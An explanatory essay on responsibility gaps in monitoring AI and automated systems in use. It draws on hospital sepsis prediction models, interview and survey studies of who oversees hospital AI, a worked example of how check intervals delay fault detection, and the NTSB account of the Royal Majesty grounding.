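# Responsibility gaps in the use of AI and autonomous systems: who watches the system, and how hazards are missed

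## What it takes to oversee a system in use

A responsibility gap exists when a harm or a duty seems to call for a responsible person, but nobody fits that role. With AI and autonomous systems, it can take two forms. In the first, a machine injures someone, and neither its builders nor its operators seem to deserve the blame. In the second, a machine in daily use goes wrong for weeks, and nobody had the job of checking it. Philosophers have written mostly about the first form, but the second arises earlier, while someone can still prevent the harm.

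Monitoring means repeatedly checking a system's status while it is in use: whether it is running, which mode it is in, what inputs it is using, how accurate it is, and whether it is operating within the conditions its makers built it for. Oversight is monitoring together with the authority and ability to correct or stop the system. A missed hazard is a danger that people could have detected in time, but that nobody detected or acted on.

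### A sepsis score and the people around it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so many US hospitals run software that tries to detect it before staff do. One widely used program is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. It gives each patient in the emergency department or on the wards a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). An alert appears when the score passes a threshold, which each health system sets for itself (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the original from 2018, which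 had done poorly in several outside tests.

Epic is the developer here, the organisation that builds the system and sells it. The hospital is the deployer, which puts it to use in its own work. The nurses and doctors who work with the score are its operators. A typical division of views and powers looks like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design, test results and known weak spots | The model itself, and the advice on setting it up |
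| Deployer (management or an AI committee) | Local accuracy, if someone measures it | Whether to use the model, which version, the alert threshold, who sees the scores |
| IT department | Data feeds, error logs, software updates | The connections between the records system and the model |
| Department head | Staffing, treatment routines, complaints from the ward | Who answers alerts, and how fast |
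| Nurse | The patient and the alert | Bedside care; can also report a problem |
| Doctor | The patient, the alert, the test results | Treatment, including whether to disregard the alert |
| Regulator | What the developer submits, and reported incidents | The conditions for selling the software |

The deployer of a sepsis model has to decide what score should trigger an alert, and the right threshold can differ widely between hospitals. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues compared, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases. Even at thresholds matched to each site, only 13% to 26% of the hospital stays that the model flagged involved sepsis.

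Knowledge of a system, like power over it, is spread across different people. Drawing on their experience of installing models at two US hospitals, Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024) report in *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* that the engineer who puts a model into service typically knows little about the choices its builders made. The clinicians know the patients but may not care about the technical details. The paper recommends an "operational home", a team responsible for keeping the model running.

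The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the furthest from the ward, and its oversight does not place an inspector there to watch the software in use. The FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions in January 2026. The revision relaxed some rules, but software that gives a single recommendation and predicts a time-critical event stays under FDA oversight, according to the law firm analysis Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The training provider CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of software that still counts as a medical device.

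### How the status changes, and who can tell

The simplest change is a complete stop, where the server goes down and no new scores arrive. The IT department can see the gap in the data and usually an error message, but a nurse who sees only alerts cannot tell whether the model has stopped or no patients on the floor have sepsis. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that alerts that fail to fire are particularly hard to detect, and that malfunctions of hospital alert software often persist for long periods.

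In a silent failure, a system keeps producing output that looks normal but is wrong. The fault may lie outside the model. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2026) describes a trial of a health app called Oralytics in which the algorithm worked correctly, but another piece of software sent some participants blank schedules. A check of the algorithm alone would have missed the problem. Staff caught it because very few participants had any prompts on their apps. With a sepsis score, the only sign of failure may be a low score for a patient who looks very ill, which bedside staff are in a position to notice.

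A change of mode alters what the system does with its results. When Tuttle and colleagues studied the Epic score at three hospitals around Boston, it was running in "silent" mode, producing scores that the clinical teams did not see. A doctor who believes that such a model is live will wait for alerts that it cannot send. Muting is a subtler mode change. Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours to avoid repeated false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert, and the model's ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their likely explanation is that early false alarms suppress the later alerts that matter. A mode change shows up in a settings page or a log, which the IT department can read but the night nurse usually can't.

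A system's output can also change when someone edits a rule or a laboratory buys a new analyser. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) points out that thresholds, data interfaces and the code that prepares the data shape the output as much as the trained model does. In their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital switched data-management software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. IT staff have the record of the change, but they may not know that a model depended on the old format.

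Drift is loss of accuracy over time because the data or the practice around a model has changed. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, including a sepsis score whose model and threshold did not change. From the sixth month on, its ability to rank patients was slightly lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.80 before. Its calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes, fell much further, from 0.99 to 0.69 on the usual measure, which should be near 1. Missing and late inputs were observable at the moment of scoring, but establishing whether a patient had sepsis took 3 to 14 days. Four systems in one organisation can't show how common this is elsewhere, but the order of events is useful to anyone deciding what to monitor.

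The outcome records are an unreliable measure of accuracy anyway. A correct alert can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted illness, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses this problem. Payment rules also distort the records. Finlayson and colleagues note that when the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. Most wards therefore have no one well placed to detect drift, because that person would need both the scores and the later diagnoses, and would need to know how treatment and billing rules had affected those diagnoses.

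Finally, a system can work as designed and still be used in the wrong circumstances. Epic advises that the second version cannot produce accurate scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for the illness within that hour, with no blood count available. The coronavirus pandemic was a larger departure from usual conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks of the first coronavirus case. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Clinicians are the most likely to notice that the patients have changed. The original letter by Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift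 in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), therefore assigns almost every kind of change to both a hospital committee that tracks the statistics and frontline staff who report what looks odd.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Saying that the committee or the nurse is "responsible" for noticing all this can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility* examines the story and the classification he drew from it. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, and a court held him responsible for the deaths.

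The captain's duty to his passengers is role responsibility because it comes with the post, as the duty to answer sepsis alerts might come with the post of charge nurse. Causal responsibility doesn't require a person. A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck, and a software update can be responsible for wrong scores across a ward. The doctors were assessing capacity responsibility. Lacey's *Responsibility without consciousness* (2015) describes Hart's idea as two abilities, to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. The court is concerned with liability responsibility, which is about who may rightly be punished or made to pay.

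Hart's capacities are general mental abilities, which nearly every nurse has. Oversight requires a narrower test of whether a particular nurse, with a particular screen and eleven other patients, can understand what the duty requires and do it. Assigning the role in a policy document doesn't give the nurse that capacity.

The senses also differ in whether they concern the future or the past. Someone can have a duty to check the score next Monday, or be to blame for a patient's death last Monday. The two are connected because a person who neglects a duty can be blamed for what follows, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) explains with the case of a laboratory scientist. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and drops a tube of poison, she has caused the deaths that follow but does not deserve condemnation for them. She may deserve it if it was her job to keep the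 room sealed and she didn't bother.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, set out two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the action, and must have known enough about what it was and its probable consequences. Contributing causally is not enough. They add that negligent ignorance is no excuse, which may apply to a hospital that never measured its model's performance. Philosophers disagree about whether there are harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. But a hospital could easily create what looks like such a case if it never assigned anyone the forward-looking duty to oversee the model, because no one would then have failed to do their job.

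### Five links

Suppose an update to the records system renames the field that holds a laboratory result. The sepsis model can no longer find the result and calculates the patient's risk score without it. A patient who would have scored 40 now scores 15, no alert appears, and the antibiotics come hours late. Preventing this requires five things. The change has to leave a signal, and someone must have the duty to look for it. That person has to understand the signal, have the authority to act on it, and act in time.

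Oversight worked at the University of Michigan in April 2020. Nurses reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital, which had a committee with the power to respond to problems with such tools, switched the alerts off three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. Excess alerts are easier to catch than missing ones, because they annoy people until they complain. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, researchers found the first of four alert malfunctions by chance during a demonstration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*.

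The renamed field causes a jump in the share of missing inputs. If the software doesn't record that share, even diligent staff can't see the jump. The patient alert can also fail to reach staff. In the two county emergency departments that Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), the original model's alert appeared only once someone opened the patient's chart.

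Even if the software records the problem on a dashboard, the patient can still get antibiotics late because nobody reads the dashboard. The IT department assumes that the sepsis committee does, and the committee assumes that IT does. Interviews by Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that this situation is common.

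An IT analyst might instead have the duty and see the jump, but mistake it for a harmless side effect of the update because they don't know how heavily the model relies on that one result. A doctor could make a similar mistake by reading a 15 as reassurance. Burton and colleagues warn of this problem with a different sepsis program, one that recommends treatment. They note that the clinician has the final say, but a busy one may come to rely too heavily on the advice.

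A nurse's skill doesn't give her authority over the system. Suppose she notices that three plainly septic patients have low scores, and correctly works out why. She can treat those three with extra care and file a report, but she can't repair the field, lower the threshold or tell the other wards to disregard the score, so nothing changes for patients she never sees.

Overseers also need to act in time. When the Epic model correctly flagged a case, the median warning before the onset of sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems in the 2026 validation. A committee that meets monthly could understand the fault and have the power to fix it, but still act weeks too late for the patient who scored 15. Delays also occur when staff stop responding to alerts. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the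 test but fails the patient* (2026) attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model. Staff on such a ward may not read the score even after it has been repaired.

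## How monitoring goes unclaimed in hospitals

People who work with hospital AI generally know that models get worse with age. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists, and nearly all of them mentioned drift or problems caused by poor data and design. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals that build their own models. They call this a responsibility vacuum, in which many professions help deploy AI but nobody claims the work of maintaining it, and people do that work inconsistently or not at all.

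### What the interviewees described

Ten of the 21 interviewees were clinical informaticists, who specialise in the information systems used in patient care. Five were experts in law or ethics, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. All 21 did some academic research, and all but two worked in the United States. The researchers found them through personal contacts, university websites and recommendations from other interviewees, so they probably think about AI oversight more than most hospital staff do. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and an hour, and the team stopped when new interviews produced no new themes.

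The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody there was monitoring anything. Staff then settled on checking at least once a year, because some monitoring was better than none. At another large health system, a physician-scientist described putting a tool into use, then checking it at some later point and comparing its results with the published ones.

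Some teams do more monitoring. One informaticist's group measures drift in a model's predictions and always finds some, partly for harmless reasons, such as people getting more done on Mondays than on Fridays. The group sets thresholds that allow for this normal variation and tries retraining a model when its drift exceeds them. But participants who described such procedures also called them "pie in the sky".

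The longest failure in the interviews involved a laboratory system, not an AI model. A computer scientist who had worked in a hospital IT department said the system produced wrong results unnoticed for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Any model that used those results would also have gone wrong. Most participants could describe a specific model failure, and nearly all of these failures also came to light by chance or through an improvised check.

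Noticing a failing model often depends on chance, because the model can seem to work well to any one clinician. One informaticist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might see it fail for one such patient and for another some months later, and a colleague might have had a similar case the year before. Each failure would look like an isolated case, and no one would be in a position to connect them.

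### Why each group hands the job on

When the researchers asked who should monitor the models, people tended to name somebody else. One computer scientist said that machine learning researchers already had to understand ethics, deployment and much else, and doubted that it was their role to make sure a deployment was going well. The same person suggested the hospital's IT team, then ruled it out because old software was already overwhelming it, and thought the answer might be a new, well-paid job, since no existing one was a natural fit. Another computer scientist said that IT departments don't recalibrate models because they are "too busy keeping the lights on".

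Hospitals often treat clinicians as the last safeguard. A legal expert compared this to a soccer team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Clinicians mostly lack the training to judge a model's performance, and they have no spare time to do it.

These accounts are somewhat lopsided because people outside each group described its limits. Computer scientists explained why IT departments can't do the monitoring, and a legal expert explained why doctors can't. The study's four job categories did not include hospital IT, and an IT manager might have given a different reason, such as never having been asked to do it or given a budget for it.

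A second interview study, *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026), suggests that monitoring is missing from the duties that developers and health professionals see as their own. Developers felt responsible for building accurate models and reducing bias. Health professionals spoke of a responsibility to see the predictions and act on them. Neither duty includes checking whether a model that was accurate last year is still accurate. Patients thought that the health system or their own clinician should judge whether an algorithm was safe to use. Most developers and health professionals thought that no single person or organisation could be held responsible, and wanted a shared structure. One developer, however, asked for a well-informed party to decide how the tools are used and track how well they work.

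### What hospitals report about themselves

Interviews with 21 people can't show how common the neglect is. The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, funded by the US health department's technology office. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2024 answers. Among hospitals with predictive AI in their records system, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use, and 58% had done so for most or all of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", leaving only about 3% that said they did none.

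This can be consistent with the interviews because the bar was low. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data after implementation. A hospital that checked its models once, three months after launch, could give the same answer as one that checks them every morning. The yearly check that began as a stopgap would also count.

The "don't know" answers are harder to dismiss, because the association asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, probably nobody is reporting the results to them. Also, only 51% of hospitals replied. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by hospital size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had little oversight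 to report.

Later papers have misreported the 58% figure, which counts only hospitals that monitored most or all of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) states without this qualification that 58.1% of hospitals conducted monitoring in 2024. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure as "only 58.1%" and adds that most of these hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, which the survey did not cover. A reader of either paper would conclude that about four in ten hospitals did no monitoring.

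*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a third, lower figure from the same survey, with 53% of the hospitals it counted monitoring most or all of their models. The figure is probably lower because the paper also counted hospitals whose models run outside the patient record system.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes the earlier monitoring question for predictive models and a parallel one for generative AI, which writes text such as discharge summaries. For the next round, the American Hospital Association (2026) added AI agents that complete tasks by themselves to the list of tools. Neither questionnaire includes a question about how often anyone checks the tools. Meanwhile, hospitals have more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson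 and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, based on answers from 2,203. That figure includes generative AI, so it isn't comparable with the 71% that used predictive AI in 2024.

Direct measurements of the tools' performance would be better evidence than questionnaires, but they are scarce. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care. In November 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI announced a contract with the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through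 its existing network for reporting device problems, and has received the first ones.

### Several accountable parties

The 2024 survey also covered who in the hospital was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Respondents could choose more than one of the five answers. Chang and colleagues report that 74% did so, and 13% chose all five. The most common answer was a committee for predictive AI (66%), followed by department heads (60%), a committee for clinical decision support (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%).

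Responsibility for monitoring may have become so diffuse that each party assumes another is doing it. Some of the interviews with Owens and colleagues suggest this. A computer scientist recommended gathering a broad team for decisions about AI, partly because if the decisions turned out wrong, "you can all share the blame together". Including nurses and patients in such a team is sensible, but if everyone shares the blame equally, no member has much reason to check the dashboard regularly.

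The low figure for IT staff fits this reading. If IT staff have no part in evaluating the model, somebody has to tell the committee that a data field has been renamed. But the question was about evaluation, and an IT department could be watching the feeds every day without being accountable for judging the model's accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tend to view the hospitals' arrangements more favorably, comparing them to the "three lines of defense" that banks use for their quantitative models: front-line operations, a risk management team and internal auditors. In a hospital, the department head might follow up complaints about alerts while the AI committee reviews accuracy. An auditor would then confirm that the committee had met and looked at real data. Having several parties helps in this arrangement because each has a different task and the later ones are there in case the earlier ones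 fail.

The survey recorded who was accountable but not what they did, so it doesn't show which reading is right. None of the five options was an internal auditor, so even a hospital that selected all five hasn't shown that it has the third line. Chang and colleagues note that the number and choice of parties varied between hospitals, which doesn't suggest that they all follow an established model.

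A hospital could find out whether anyone is monitoring an AI tool by asking each of its five accountable parties what they check, how often, and what they may do about a problem. Schabacker wants health systems to settle who has the authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's report divides this authority into three decisions: overriding the system on the spot, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to switch back on. If the hospital can name who makes each decision, the five parties may well be layers of oversight, but if they only name each other, nobody is monitoring the tool.

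Listing who is responsible isn't enough either. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps both in assigning responsibilities and in carrying them out. The term doesn't imply that no law applies, so a hospital could have legal obligations and a complete chart of duties and still have a vacuum if people don't carry out those duties.

### Does it pay not to know?

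Owens and colleagues also offer a less innocent explanation than work falling between professions. They draw on the sociologist Linsey McGoey's idea of strategic ignorance, in which an organisation avoids learning something because ignorance serves its interests. They argue that institutions don't always have to answer for harms they say they never knew about. Harm from a model is already hard to prove, because the patient was ill and a lawyer would have to show that the score caused the harm, rather than the illness or the doctor. Proving it is even harder if the hospital never measured the model's accuracy. A hospital that did measure it may have a record of the decline, and then has to either pay for a repair or explain why it didn't.

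Interviewees said that people in the field know about drift and bias but press ahead because they fear being "left behind". This is good evidence that hospitals put speed first, but not that they value ignorance. None of the interviewees quoted in the paper describes a hospital refusing monitoring for fear of what it would find, although anyone who had made that decision would have good reason not to tell a researcher. Owens and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees' answers may depend on their position and on how willing they were to talk about failures.

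Cost, staff turnover and poor tools could produce the same neglect without anyone wanting it. One informaticist described hiring junior engineers, the only ones the institution could afford, and training them until they left for better pay. The institution then lost what they knew about the models. Few participants could name a monitoring product they were satisfied with, and the field hasn't agreed on what to measure.

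Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* that local evaluation also takes money, skilled analysts and enough patients. One hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition. The technical demands can also be high. Conteh and colleagues report that DEPLOYR, a system for deploying and monitoring models, required cloud computing services, specialised code libraries, access to the hospital's data warehouse with ethics approval, and registration with Epic's app programme.

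*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026) treats monitoring as a recurring service that needs an owner. Counting it as general IT overhead can hide whether existing staff have time for it without dropping other work. UW Health in Wisconsin, one of the paper's examples, has dashboards and a weekly review, so an organisation can do this work if it is willing to pay for it.

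The survey gives some evidence that a lack of money and staff holds hospitals back more than fear of finding out does. In the figures from Chang and colleagues, 65% of large hospitals monitored most or all of their models, compared with 53% of small ones. The gap was wider between hospitals in multi-hospital systems (62%) and independent hospitals (38%). If fear were the main obstacle, large institutions might be expected to monitor less, since they have more to lose in a lawsuit and more lawyers to warn them.

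Among for-profit hospitals, 81% reported monitoring, compared with 56% of non-profits, which also fits poorly with the idea that ignorance is profitable. The for-profit figure needs some caution. Those hospitals gave nearly identical figures for accuracy, bias and monitoring (83%, 83% and 81%), possibly because a few chains' head offices answered for many hospitals.

Hospitals also neglect systems when not knowing about problems brings them no obvious benefit. For example, no one clearly gained from six months of wrong laboratory results. One interview participant said that health care is poor at ongoing monitoring, with or without AI.

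A weaker version of the claim still stands. Hospitals may neglect monitoring without wanting ignorance, as long as ignorance has few consequences for them. They can announce a new model, but nobody sees the failures that monitoring prevents, so monitoring is easy to cut when money is short. Cheap monitoring would help distinguish the two explanations. Bielick and colleagues want vendors to supply ready-made tools for testing models locally. If hospitals had such tools and left them switched off, the case for strategic ignorance would be much stronger.

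### Failures that researchers found

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a clinical model that did worse than its users had reason to expect. When researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Bielick and colleagues describe this as far below the advertised performance. The result is dated, since hundreds of hospitals now run the second version, but it came from a research study rather than routine monitoring. The poor performance may also have had little to do with drift. A model can perform poorly at a given hospital from the first day, in which case a local test before launch would have found the problem sooner than later monitoring.

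Ordinary accuracy checks can also miss a failure completely. Owens and colleagues cite a widely used algorithm for deciding which patients should get extra help. Using predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs cut the number of Black patients who qualified by more than half. To find the problem, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. A hospital that only compared predicted costs with actual ones might have found nothing wrong, because people who receive less care also cost less.

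Conteh and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in real use across several hospitals, where its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 over 19 weeks. Investigators found this because they kept measuring after launch. A hospital that relied on the published result would have thought the tool was nearly perfect. Nobody knows how many hospitals are in that position with other models, because the only recorded cases are the ones somebody noticed.

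### What a late check costs

Several of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed borrowed ideas from other fields, including the role of laboratory director, which US rules require every hospital laboratory to fill. One informaticist wanted something like a car's service manual, with checks at fixed intervals, such as a review of drift and performance every three months. The figures below illustrate the effect of the interval and don't come from any hospital.

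Suppose a model scores 20 patients a day who are developing a dangerous condition. It normally misses 20% of them, or four a day. Then a faulty update raises the miss rate to 35%, or seven a day, so the model misses three more patients each day the fault continues. A missed alert doesn't necessarily lead to a death, because nurses and doctors will recognise many of the patients without the score.

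The hospital checks the model every *T* days, and we assume for now that a check always detects the fault. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, it goes undetected for *T*/2 days on average. That is about 183 days and 550 extra misses with yearly checks, or 15 days and 45 extra misses with checks every 30 days.

Now suppose that staff skip half the scheduled checks at random, perhaps because the ward is busy or the analyst has left. When a fault occurs, the next scheduled check is still *T*/2 days away on average. There is a 1/2 chance that staff skip that check, which adds *T* days to the delay, a 1/4 chance that they skip both that check and the next, which adds another *T* days, and so on. The expected number of skipped checks before one is done is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the mean delay is *T*/2 + *T* = 1.5*T*, three times what it would be if staff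 did every check.

| Scheduled interval | Mean delay, every check done | Extra misses | Mean delay, half skipped | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 183 days | about 550 | 548 days | about 1,640 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 | 135 days | 405 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 | 45 days | 135 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | about 11 | 10.5 days | about 32 |

If staff miss half of their monthly checks at random, they detect faults no sooner on average than if they did every check on a quarterly schedule. The mean delay is 1.5 months in both cases. It would be one month if staff skipped exactly every second monthly check. Random skipping causes a longer delay because it leaves some very long gaps, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

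The same arithmetic applies to checks that staff carry out but that don't always detect the fault. A check with a one-in-two chance of detecting it also gives a mean delay of 1.5*T. How well a check works depends heavily on the number of patients. The hospital in the example has 600 patients with the condition in a month, and the fault raises the misses from about 120 to 210. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 10, so the jump is unmistakable. In a small hospital with one such patient a day, the misses would rise from 6 to 10 or 11, with typical chance variation of about 2, and someone could easily put the rise down to chance.

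Diagnoses also take time to settle, up to 14 days for the sepsis score that Kopanitsa followed. A 14-day wait adds 42 misses in this example, which nearly doubles the total for monthly checks but barely changes it for yearly ones. Daily accuracy checks would still involve that wait, but a daily count of missing inputs could catch some faults without waiting for diagnoses.

Slow drift is harder to catch than a sudden fault. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records, in which performance declined gradually and most noticeably at one year. Suppose the miss rate in the example climbs steadily from 20% to 35% over a year. A yearly check would then allow about 180 extra misses on average, provided it detects the drift however far it has progressed. Monthly checks help less than the table suggests, because after 30 days the miss rate has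 risen by little more than one percentage point, which is within the normal variation for 600 patients. The team can see the rise within a few months if it compares each result with the model's accuracy at launch, but it may never notice the rise if it compares each month only with the one before.

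## Accidents in which the people on watch did not notice

The evidence from hospitals comes mostly from interviews and surveys, which rarely establish what a particular person saw at a particular moment. Transport accidents leave better records, because ships and test cars log their positions and settings, and investigators can compare those logs with what the crew remember. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has reconstructed two accidents in which people assigned to watch an automated system did not notice the danger in time. The first developed over a day and a half, and the second in less than six seconds.

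### A ship steering by estimated positions

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

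A GPS receiver supplied the ship's position to an autopilot, which corrected for wind and current to keep the ship on a programmed track. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. It ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not establish what had pulled it apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating the position from the last known one using speed and heading. The estimate did not account for the east-northeast wind, which slowly pushed the ship off its track. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 and a half hours, an average of half a knot, or a quarter of a metre per second, which nobody on a moving ship would feel.

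The receiver and the autopilot came from different manufacturers, which had made incompatible assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked its estimated positions as invalid in its output, and Raytheon assumed that any device using the data would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions, so it didn't program the autopilot to check. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver working by dead reckoning. STN Atlas said that nobody had told it during the ship's construction that the receiver could switch to this mode.

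The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if its own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two estimates were practically identical, so the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

The ship had an independent source of position, an older system called Loran-C that uses radio stations on land, but the autopilot could not compare the two receivers. An automatic comparison would have needed a limit looser than 200 metres, because the receivers could differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. Even with a limit of one mile, a drift of half a knot would have exceeded it in a little over two hours.

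### What the officers could see

The GPS receiver signalled the change of mode with a one-second series of chirps. For the rest of the voyage it displayed the letters SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The letters were much smaller than the position figures, on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It could be connected to a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The console showed the estimated positions exactly as it had shown the satellite ones.

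The officers still had reason to look at the receiver every hour, because the master (captain) required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart and they took the figures from the GPS. If they did this as they testified, they read the screen about 30 times while it displayed the warning. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, and all said they had not seen them on their watches.

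The NTSB offered several explanations. Brief losses of the satellite signal had been common on this ship, and they usually made the radar map jump and set off the autopilot's loud alarm. The officers had come to rely on that alarm, which was only a backup, and had stopped checking the receiver's own display. Wiener and Curry had described this habit in 1980 as "primary/backup inversion". The letters had also appeared during these harmless interruptions, so the officers may have learned to ignore them. The GPS had also worked well for more than three years.

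The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested that the next stage of development would be to automate the supervision too.

### Three officers and a master

The duty to watch was clear. Three officers took turns on four-hour watches, each with one or two seamen as lookouts. Company rules required the officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify how to check it or require anyone to compare the GPS with Loran-C.

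The navigator had compared the GPS and Loran-C receivers about half an hour after departure, before the cable failed, and found their positions within about a mile of each other. The chief officer testified that he compared them again at 17:00 and 18:00 the next day and that they were still only about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the gap would by then have been about 14 miles, and the NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C. It concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but he would have needed another way to learn that the GPS had failed.

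The next chance to catch the error came at the BA buoy, at the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from BA. He could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but the GPS showed the ship on track, so he took the echo to be BA. When the master phoned, the chief officer told him that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar. He did not say that he had been unable to see it, and the master didn't ask. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, was not told this either.

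Over the next two hours the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged these warnings but did nothing. He never found the next buoy, BB, but twice told the master that he had seen it. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed the buoy.

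The equipment could also have warned him. Officers normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the normal setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer had shortened the range of the one radar in use from 12 miles to 6, and the longer range would have shown him Nantucket.

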